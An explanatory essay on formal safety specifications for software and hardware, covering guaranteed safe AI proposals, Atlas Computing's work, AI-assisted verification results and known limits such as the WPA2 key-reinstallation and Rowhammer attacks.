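# Can harm be formally specified in narrow domains such as software and hardware?

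## What is a formal safety specification, and why start with software and hardware?

A formal specification states, in a mathematical language, what a system must always or never do. Engineers can then try to prove, by machine-checked deduction, that a program or design meets the specification for every possible input, not only the inputs somebody thought to test. This is called formal verification, and it has a long history in aircraft software, compilers and cryptography. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed extending the idea to AI. It gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a proof, or at least a calculated bound, showing that its risk of causing harm is acceptably small.

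Such a proof needs a definition of harm that a computer can check, and critics doubt that anyone can write one. Some supporters answer that work should begin with software, secure hardware and the control systems of critical infrastructure, where the definition is short.

### The parts of a guarantee

The three components of guaranteed safe AI are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A safety specification is a formal description of which effects of a system are acceptable. The terms "threat model" and "trusted base" come from computer security. A login system that requires a six-digit code can illustrate all five terms.

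| Term | Meaning | In the login system |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | What the system must always or never do, in a mathematical language | No session opens on an account unless someone has submitted the code stored for it |
| World model | A mathematical description of the system's surroundings, relative to which a proof holds | Codes are random, and their owners keep them secret |
| Verifier | The program or procedure that checks the evidence that the system meets its specification | A proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof about the login program |
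| Threat model | The stated list of what an attacker can and cannot do | The attacker can send the server any message but cannot read its memory |
| Trusted base | Everything the proof takes for granted | The specification, the assumptions above, the proof checker, the compiler and the processor |

The guarantee then takes this form: relative to world model M, the probability that the system violates specification S is at most ε. In symbols:

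P_M(system violates S) ≤ ε

A complete formal proof is the case where ε is zero.

The guarantee depends heavily on M, the world model. The specification in the table covers only the program's inputs and outputs, so a proof can bring ε to zero without any model of how people behave. But the owner of an account wants to keep attackers out. Suppose the system locks an account after ten wrong codes. An attacker who can only guess then succeeds with probability at most 10 in 1,000,000, so ε is 0.00001. If users pick their birthdays as codes, or read them out to a caller who pretends to be from the bank, the proof is still valid but ε no longer bounds the real risk. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. Without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, and harm usually depends on outcomes.

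They also give a simple rule for the case where the world model may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if δ is one in a million, but about 37% if δ is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid. They answer people who find this discouraging by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. That seems right, though the explicit assumptions may still be false.

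Practitioners look for problems in the trusted base. The Beneficial AI Foundation's slides on software verification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, list the usual objections about what can invalidate a proof: the compiler may have a bug, the model may be too abstract, or the specification may be wrong. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality, with a gap between each layer and the next. A proof about a program closes the gap between specification and implementation but leaves the other two open.

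### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no safety specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges assesses the system by intuition and preference.
- Level 2: the rules are in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets them.
- Level 3: people write formal rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
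- Level 4: the specification is in logic at the top, but neural networks supply the link between some human concepts and the physical world.
- Level 5: AI systems assemble the specification from parts, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal rules by hand for comprehensive safety properties, with substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

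The order reflects payoff. It is no guide to how far one can trust a specification today: level 4 ranks above level 3 even though part of its meaning sits inside a network that nobody can read. (The same paper grades world models from 0 to 5 and verifiers from 0 to 10, and counts only the top three verifier levels as giving strong guarantees.)

The login rule belongs at level 3, and in some fields work at that level is ordinary engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine in the design of automatic controllers, and frequently achievable for traditional software and for AI with a specific domain. Their examples include collision avoidance for robots, drones that stay within a safe region, and the security of medical device software. A rule for a drone might be that it must always fly at a height of at least 10 metres and stay at least 5 metres from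 the nearest obstacle. Both quantities are already variables in the controller's model, and sensors measure them, so two engineers with the same flight log will agree on whether the drone broke the rule.

By contrast, the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify formally. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who takes it. Taking two painkillers may be fine for one person and dangerous for another with kidney disease, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. One could instead forbid advice that the system itself "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. Even with all the facts, people would still disagree about edge cases, because harm is a vague word. Dalrymple and colleagues cite several theoretical proposals for formal definitions of harm and causation, but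 concede that neither term is easy to formalise in general.

One alternative to specifying harm directly is to use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and tracks harm well in normal situations. The paper raises the problem of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system that optimises hard enough may find the cases where the proxy no longer tracks harm. Learning the specification from human judgements is also difficult, because even unlimited data are usually compatible with more than one reward function (a numerical score for behaviour), and the function that training produces is itself hard to interpret.

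Specifications in narrow domains still rely on some proxies. In the login system, the stored code stands in for the account's owner, so the system satisfies the specification even when it admits a thief who tricked the owner into revealing the code. A server that never lets anybody in also satisfies it, unless another rule requires the server to accept correct codes. But the rule is only one sentence long, so a reader can find such flaws by thinking about it for a few minutes.

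The difficulty also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Nobody can formally define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the image classifier in a self-driving car has no adequate specification, but the car as a whole may still have one, stated in terms of collisions and distances. Dalrymple and colleagues take this point from earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues. It means that level 3 covers somewhat more than a list of hard-to-define concepts would suggest.

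### The case for a narrow start

The main reason to start with software and hardware is that the definition of harm can be short enough for people to write down now, read, and argue about. A second reason is that partial success is useful. A verified login system still keeps intruders out even if the most ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI turn out to be impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues stress critical infrastructure, such as water supply, power grids and nuclear plants, because they think its vulnerability to cyberattack may be one of the most likely routes to catastrophe today.

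They also expected early work to make later work cheaper. A company that relies on testing has to pay for new tests with each new model, whereas good specifications and scalable proof methods would be reusable. In 2024, proofs about even fairly simple software took a lot of highly specialised labour, but they expected AI to take over much of it, and thought that an AI that deals only with a theorem prover would be comparatively safe to train. They also predicted that useful products would give people a reason to keep building, but offered no figures on demand.

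For first tasks that need no complex specification, they borrow a list from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro:

- machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials
- DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens
- AI hardware that works only in a permitted location, expires after a set time, or has a remote throttle or kill switch
- sensors that detect tampering and erase their private keys

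The login rule is easier because it concerns symbols inside a computer. A rule about pathogens or tampering concerns physical things, so a proof about them is only as reliable as the model of the chemistry or the casing.

The paper's worked examples become much less formal once they move beyond software. For translating a program from C into Rust, the specification is that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one is free of listed classes of security flaw. The world model consists of conditions on the inputs and a threat model. An engineer could start on this now, although equivalence gets complicated when the two programs differ a lot in structure. For household robots, by contrast, the specification includes the requirement that no harm comes to humans, and for an AI that manages the climate, it is to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy. These goals are stated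 in plain English and still have to be formalized.

An example in between is replacing old, buggy software with verified software. The specification is the old code's intended function plus an absence of bugs. The intended function is rarely written down, so someone has to recover it from the code or from the people who use it, and then check that the formal version matches what they meant. Atlas Computing took up this problem.

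### Atlas Computing

Evan Miyazono, an applied physicist who had led research at the technology company Protocol Labs, started the nonprofit Atlas Computing in October 2023. He had worked closely with Dalrymple at Protocol Labs, and Atlas set out to build practical tools around the ideas in Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. Atlas took no money from ARIA. At launch, it reported a staff of two, Miyazono and the software lead Daniel Windham, and nearly $1 million in funding, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to organisations working on AI risk.

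Under the plan, users would write a specification that lists at least the baseline safety requirements, and would probe it with tools that don't use machine learning. A separate system would use the specification to generate candidate solutions, each with evidence that it complies, and software would check the evidence automatically. Atlas contrasted this with the usual arrangement, in which people review AI output by hand, if at all. It also compared the plan with Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs against principles written by people. Those principles are so nuanced that it takes a language model to apply them. Atlas wanted to add objective rules beneath them, enforced by a program that does not learn.

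In *Atlas Computing updates* (2024), a February letter to supporters, Miyazono argued for starting small. Miyazono reasoned that AI can have quantitative safety guarantees in scoped domains, as other kinds of engineering do, and that if Atlas could show that such products are easy and rewarding to build, research effort might move towards defensive capabilities. Work on the gaps between domains could come later, "rather than aiming for alignment in one fell swoop". The letter does not explain how guarantees for separate domains would be combined, which is the first thing a sceptic would ask about.

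Atlas chose two domains to begin with. The software project has the fuller rationale, in Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page brief. The worry there is that AI code generators will learn to patch vulnerabilities and to exploit them at about the same time, which favours attackers because patches take time to deploy. Verified software would remove many of the holes in advance. The obstacle was cost: in one project, verified code cost roughly twice as much as comparable unverified code. Atlas therefore wanted AI tools that would

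- generate specifications from natural language
- help people understand and compare specifications and find their edge cases
- write programs from specifications with little human input
- supply proofs, or other objective evidence, that the programs comply

In the brief, success means a larger community of specialists and very broad adoption of the tools. Both measure uptake, and a poor specification could spread as widely as a good one. The emphasis on people reflects what Miyazono was hearing. Contacts at Amazon Web Services and several US government agencies supported using AI to scale up verification, and the main limit seemed to be a shortage of talent. Miyazono (2025) returned to that shortage in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* and suggested that automation could soon make up for it.

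The first product of the software work was a roadmap, which Atlas developed with the Topos Institute, a research organisation. A May 2024 talk, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, was to include simple demonstrations of what language models could do without special training, according to its abstract. The abstract also recommends building programs so that they are correct by construction, rather than having a model write them one token at a time.

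The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences then funded work on specifications themselves. Atlas was to develop an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications for code (Schmidt Sciences, *Evan Miyazono*). Miyazono planned to start with descriptions of cryptography in ordinary language and hoped to try other kinds of policy later (*Atlas Computing updates*, March 2025). Cryptography is a sensible place to begin because its standards are already close to mathematics. For the same reason, success there would be little evidence that the tool could handle vaguer rules.

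Validation is the hard half of the task because a proof checker can confirm that code meets a specification, but no checker can confirm that the specification says what its writers meant. In the talk announcement *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono asked whether finding and labelling clusters among the states a program can reach would separate intended behaviour from unintended. If so, a user could look at a handful of clusters and notice one that should not exist. Miyazono did not report a result.

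Atlas hired Jason Gross to do the work for the ten months of the grant, but he left early. Miyazono, in *Atlas Computing updates* (April 2025), reported that Atlas had spun Gross out to pursue ambitious projects in autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary language or existing code into formal statements. Alexandre Rademaker and Shaowei Lin joined the specification tool part-time. The Beneficial AI Foundation also became a partner in the project. Atlas would generate and validate specifications, and the foundation would verify that code met them. Atlas wrote monthly progress reports for Schmidt Sciences, but it appears to have published no finished tool, and Miyazono's letters of November 2025 and February 2026 do not mention one. By contrast, Gross's company, Theorem, used AI to translate 1,276 problems from one proof language to another and to prove every translation equivalent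 to the original, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. The original problems served as the specifications, so Theorem did not have to work out what anyone intended.

The other initial project was a specification language for biochemistry. Atlas wanted to show that an objective language could describe a physical system, and thought that a list of bioactivity parameters might serve as one. A contest in forecasting toxicity would test it, modeled on CASP, the long-running competition in predicting protein structures. Of everything Atlas proposed, this came closest to specifying harm in the everyday sense, because a toxic molecule injures people. But proof alone cannot get far here. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells which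 have to come from data. In February 2024 Miyazono gave the contest lower priority for a month or two, though finding someone to lead it remained one of the year's top goals. There is no sign that the contest, the one early test of the narrow-start argument outside computing, ever took place, and Atlas has published no specification language for biochemistry.

Atlas also did some work on secure hardware for AI chips, which it spun out in early 2025 as a company called Earendil.

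Much of Atlas's visible output in 2025 was meetings. About 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy attended a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in the spring. In the autumn, Atlas organised FMxAI 2025, a conference on formal methods and machine learning. Miyazono reported in *Atlas Computing updates* (November 2025) that 70% of survey respondents would attend again and highly recommend it to colleagues. That is a decent score for a conference, but it isn't evidence for or against the idea that harm can be specified.

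The same letter introduced a new strategy, which Atlas said in February 2026 it was ready to carry out. Atlas now aims to create organisations that tackle neglected problems on the way to what Miyazono, in *Atlas Computing updates* (February 2026), calls an "AI Resilient future". It starts from a problem, designs a solution, and then recruits people to pursue it. Its lists of problems cover biosecurity and the protection of AI models from theft as well as cybersecurity, so formal specification, once the organisation's central idea, is now one of several methods. Dalrymple's programme changed course in the same period, when ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a single large team, as the newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported.

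Some formal work continues at Atlas. Rademaker is technical lead of CSLib, a project to express the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean, and has begun to formalise an Amazon library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Funders still support Atlas after its change of direction. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*, a page of public accounts, showed that it had raised about $2.07 million by the spring of 2026, including $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences and $75,000 from Amazon. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $2,049,000 and $727,000 for general support, together more than Atlas had ever raised through those accounts.

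## Can harm be written down for software?

For some kinds of harm, yes, and engineers do it routinely. The difficulty depends on how much the author of the specification has to know about the program's purpose. Specifications for software come in three kinds:

- The program never commits a known type of fault. For example, every access to an array (a numbered row of memory cells) stays within its bounds.
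- The program behaves like a reference, such as an older program or a published standard.
- The program does everything its users intend.

The bounds rule is the easiest to write down because it is the same for every program. If an array has n cells, every index i that the program uses must satisfy 0 ≤ i < n. Specifying equivalence requires a trusted reference. To specify full intended behaviour, somebody has to work out what the users want, including in situations they have never thought about. The US defence department has drafted a similar scale for its contractors. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, puts a certificate of memory safety at level 3 of 5, proofs of stated properties at level 4, and full functional correctness, with proofs of security against a defined threat model, at level 5.

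### Sorting a list

Even a tiny program shows why full behaviour is hard to specify. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The obvious specification is that the output is in ascending order:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. So the specification must also require the output to contain each number exactly as many times as the input does. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one correct output for every list of numbers.

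The specification for sorting a list still leaves out a lot. It allows a program to try every ordering until it finds the sorted one. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so this could take 77 years at a billion orderings per second. The specification also doesn't limit memory or forbid the program from sending a copy of the list to a stranger. If the list holds customer records sorted by surname, the specification doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first. Someone can add a clause for each of these problems, but only after thinking of the problem.

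In practice, verified programs can be too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent produced verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy programming problems. When the researchers converted these to Python and ran the original tests, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Of 52 verified solutions to medium problems, only 6 passed, and the rest also ran out of time or memory. The proofs did prevent wrong answers, but most of the programs were unusable, though some of the slowness may come from the conversion to Python.

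### Known faults

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, Jason Gross's company, using fuzz harnesses in place of hand-written specifications. Fuzz harnesses are short programs, which developers already maintain, that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes.

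*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Software turns each harness into a theorem stating that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The project covered 239 entry points and uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

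Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually exercises a library in only one way. Their example is a small library that lets a program open, read and close a block of data. The library compares the size of each read with the total size of the block instead of with the number of bytes left. If the block has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct, but any program that reads in two steps can still trigger the bug.

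This is a good objection, and it shows that even the easiest kind of specification depends on purpose more than it seems to. "No access out of bounds" has to hold for all legitimate uses of the library, and someone has to say which uses are legitimate. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to extract the rules for legitimate use from the code and documentation of 29 libraries, and checked the resulting harnesses by hand. The new harnesses allow any legal sequence of calls but are harder to prove safe, so the team has published them as challenges for others.

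A more basic limit is that some harmful programs contain none of the listed faults. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents built proofs for parts of a widely used compression library over 1,595 sessions, while humans controlled the models and specifications. Somebody had planted a backdoor in the library in 2024. A proof of memory safety would not have exposed it, because a backdoor can handle memory correctly.

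### Equivalence, and code whose purpose nobody wrote down

The translation from C to Rust that Dalrymple and colleagues propose calls mainly for an equivalence specification:

new(x) = old(x) for every permitted input x

Requiring the new program to behave like the old one can conflict with requiring it to contain none of the listed security flaws. If the old program overruns its memory on some input, the new one cannot both copy that behaviour and be safe, so an engineer has to exclude the input or decide what should happen. In other cases, nobody needs to know what the program is for, which makes translation a good early task. But the new program will also inherit mistakes that are not on the list, so if the old one rounds invoices wrongly, the new one must do so too.

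Cryptography has better specifications to check code against than most fields because its standards define the algorithms precisely. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes checking the company's cryptographic library against such standards. Engineers optimise the shipped code for particular processors, so it rarely looks like the algorithm in the standard, and they can easily introduce errors that a proof of equivalence would catch.

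Rewriting legacy code to be "bug-free" is much harder to specify, because a bug is a departure from the intended function, and the old code is only evidence of what that function was. If a payroll program pays nothing for hours worked after midnight, that may be a bug, or another program may handle night shifts. Nobody can tell which from the code alone, so someone has to ask the payroll office.

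Such faults are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A language model can often guess an unwritten rule from context, but someone who knows the software's purpose must confirm the guess before it can serve as a specification.

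### The track record

The best-known success with full functional correctness is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires for every input. The kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

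DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested such methods under attack in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, partly on seL4. They concentrated on memory safety, communications and keeping the parts of the system separate, rather than trying to specify everything a helicopter should do. Before the rebuild, a red team of hired attackers could take over the aircraft fairly easily. Afterwards, the team had six weeks and access to one part of the Little Bird's computer, but could not break out of that part to disrupt the flight. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, treats HACMS as the leading demonstration that formal methods can withstand serious attack on real vehicles. The result is strong evidence, though six weeks of failed attacks do not prove that no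 attack exists.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) that their developers had proved correct. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the proved protocols; all 16 were in the trusted base, the parts that the proofs assume are correct.

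The same thing happened more recently to libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of its developers, described how a bug in a low-level layer made the library produce wrong outputs. The developers had said that the bug was only in that layer, which Symbolic Software considered accurate but misleading. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for the developers that documentation must state precisely what is verified and against which specification, and said they had begun revising theirs.

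In the case of WPA2, the security standard for Wi-Fi, the trouble was in the property itself. A phone and a router use a four-message handshake to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read some of the traffic anyway:

1. The router sends the third message, and the phone installs the key.
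2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter that gives each packet a fresh number.
4. The phone now encrypts different packets with the same key and number, which lets the attacker work out their contents.

The attack does not contradict the proof, because the key stays secret throughout. The theorem had no clause about how often a device may install a key. Such a clause is easy to write and seems obvious now, but twelve years passed before anyone published the attack that showed it was needed.

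### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying software was the work of writing proofs. AI has removed much of that work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent attempted 217 lemmas from RustBelt, a body of expert-level safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries, and proved them all without expert help, although experts had already written the lemma statements.

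In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied AI to the code of the Signal messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor's behaviour. Autonomous agents wrote the proofs, while a human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because a program checks them. But an error in the 26,000 trusted lines, which would fill a book of about 500 pages, could make the whole proof worthless.

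*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED article reporting that the work took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. The researchers also ran the system on old versions of Signal with known holes, and it correctly did not verify them. This is a useful check because a specification that was too weak would have let the old versions pass, but it can only test for known holes.

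Benchmarks show how fast proving has improved. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, a task they call vericoding. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, though that test only requires the model to complete the annotations that help the verifier check an existing program (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). VeriContest, a new benchmark of 946 Rust problems, looked much harder in May 2026. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but could supply the proof for only 14%. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had presented a solution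 to the benchmark.

Models are worse at writing specifications. AI4FM, a research group at Loyola University Chicago, asked 30 language models to turn 205 descriptions in ordinary language into TLA+, a language for specifying how systems change over time. At best, 26.6% of the results were grammatical and 8.6% were correct in meaning. These figures are from March 2026 and probably understate what the strongest models can do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites another benchmark, SysMoBench, in which leading models scored nearly 100% on grammar but only about 46% on agreement with the code being specified. In one case, Claude was asked to specify how a particular database implements the Raft protocol. It largely reproduced the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the database's implementation.

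Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in specifications being difficult, but their examples are convincing. In one, a model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it, including 51. A checker would accept the proof. They also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, though only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

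People make such mistakes too. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their own benchmark that allowed trivial solutions, partly because AI had translated them incorrectly and partly because the people who wrote them had left something out. VeriContest tests for this by including altered outputs that a correct specification must reject. This catches the empty-list trick only if someone includes an empty list among those outputs.

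HighVoltage is a project to test how far AI can get in verifying code that critical infrastructure already uses. Galois, a verification company, and Math, Inc. set out to verify about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the handshake of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and paid for the project. Galois would use an established toolchain in Rocq, and Math, Inc. would try newer tools in Lean. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* lists earlier proofs about the protocol itself, including a proof that its keys stay secret. But code that implements a correct protocol can still be faulty, as Robben and Vanhoef emphasise in *Security Testing of WireGuard Implementations*. The goal of HighVoltage is to prove that the deployed code follows the protocol and is memory safe.

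Galois' project page, *High Voltage*, promises either a proof or a detailed account of what went wrong, and describes either outcome as a win. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Signal result has since answered part of the question, because it connected security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used protocol.

### Decades to define security

Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, doubts that good specifications will come quickly. In a 2024 discussion with Steve Omohundro, Dai pointed out that cryptographers took decades to formally define security concepts that seem much simpler than the safety of an AI. They still get some proofs wrong, and they sometimes get the definition of security wrong, so that a scheme with a valid proof turns out to be insecure. Dai expected these problems to be worse for proofs that an AI is safe.

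Omohundro replied that the immediate danger is AI-driven attacks on infrastructure, and that defences without formal, proven rules will probably fail. Omohundro wants people to start work now, including deciding which classes of attack to cover and what to guarantee against each, and thinks the harder philosophical questions can wait. Any formal claim of security would hold only against a stated class of attackers.

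This is a reasonable case for starting, but it does not refute Dai. The Signal proofs cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that stealing current keys does not expose past messages. DeepMind could prove this in weeks because cryptographers had already spent years working out what to prove. No one has yet shown that AI can shorten that earlier stage by as much. Progress is likely to be slower in most fields, which lack such definitions.

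ARIA's May 2026 funding call addresses the risk of a bad specification. It offers £20 million for three to six teams that build and verify security-critical software, and for one independent red team that attacks it. Each team must state its specification, threat model and remaining assumptions, and publish all specifications and proofs. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack, and one to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA will not fund projects whose claims are vague or inflated. It planned to start the first projects in September 2026 and finish in November 2027, so there is little to judge yet.

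The call covers only "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a system. It excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. If so, even complete success would leave most of the damage, but it would prevent 30–40% of losses that total several trillion pounds a year.

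Verified cryptography has another weakness that work on the code cannot remove. Its security proofs usually show that a protocol is secure if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any attacker to solve. If somebody finds an easy way to solve the problem, the proof remains valid but no longer shows that the protocol is secure. This happened in 2022 to SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an efficient attack on its underlying mathematical problem. The attack, which took about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest set of parameters, would have worked just as well against a fully verified implementation.

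## Does a specification still hold when the system is physical?

Digital circuits are the physical devices most like software, because designers can treat a chip as a network of logic gates in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1. Specifying a circuit at that level is much like specifying a program, and often easier.

### Proofs about circuits

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. It computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. A lookup table in the division circuit lacked some entries, and Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the consequences. Testing could not have ruled out every such fault, since two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs. But the specification is short, apart from a few extra clauses for results that are too large or too small:

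output(a, b) = a ÷ b, rounded to the nearest number the chip can represent, for all a and all b ≠ 0

To check a circuit against such a rule, an engineer uses a solver program to search for an input that makes the circuit break the rule. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the design follows the rule for every input. Chip makers have a strong reason to do this because they can rarely repair a chip after selling it. Intel gave academics multi-million-dollar grants for formal methods after the division bug, according to a commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of proposed projects. Tegmark and Omohundro note in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that the industry routinely used solvers to check its designs by 2000.

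These proofs are about logic. They assume that a wire or memory cell that should hold a 1 does hold a 1.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is an attack on that assumption. It works on DRAM, the main memory of most computers:

1. The memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows and leak, so the chip recharges every row many times a second.
2. To read a row, the chip changes the voltage on that row's wire, which makes the capacitors in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster.
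3. The attacker's program reads the same row many thousands of times before the next recharge.
4. Some capacitors next door lose so much charge that their bits flip.
5. If the neighbouring row holds the table that records which memory each program may use, a flipped bit can give the attacker write access to the table, and through it to the whole memory.

In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and in 2015 researchers at Google used them to take control of a computer. The attacking program reads only memory it is allowed to read. In the logical model, reading one address does not change any other, so the model leaves out the attack and a correct proof about the software does not protect against it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties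 of the hardware.

In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro calls the existing fixes "fairly hacky" and notes that attackers have found ways around them. Omohundro thinks a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Engineers could then identify every dangerous access pattern and translate programs into equivalent ones that never produce those patterns.

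A simpler specification is that no row may be opened more than N times between two recharges. A circuit can count, so this rule is as easy to verify as division. The rule depends on physics only through N, which somebody has to measure and which tends to fall as manufacturers pack memory more densely. If N is too high for even one batch of chips, that batch is vulnerable even though the proof is valid.

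### Devices that erase, expire or stay put

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, want to extend proof to hardware in general, "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". Their basic device is a secure chip that checks a formal rule before it lets a physical action go ahead. Several of the tasks on their list concern AI chips and the keys stored in them. The rules are short, but each depends on a claim about the physical world:

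| Device | Rule | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Key store that detects tampering | When an attack of a listed kind begins, the device erases its keys before anyone can read them | The sensors respond to every listed attack, and erasing is faster than reading |
| AI chip with an expiry date | No program runs after time T | Nobody can stop or reset the clock |
| AI chip tied to a place | Programs run only inside region R | Nobody can fake the location signal |
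| Throttled AI chip | Each hour of computing uses up one valid token from a regulator | Nobody can forge tokens or rewire the chip to skip the check |

A throttle becomes a kill switch if the tokens expire quickly, because the regulator can then stop every chip by issuing no new tokens.

The key store needs a second rule, because a device that erased its keys on its first day would satisfy the one in the table. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that self-destruction gives attackers an easy way to disable a device. They suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. Ideally, they would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, which is far more ambitious than detecting every attack on a list. They propose to reach such a proof by treating a physical system as a computation and proving a limit on the error of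 that approximation. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same idea and expect immense computational complexity. They would build the model in layers, as science does when it approximates a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

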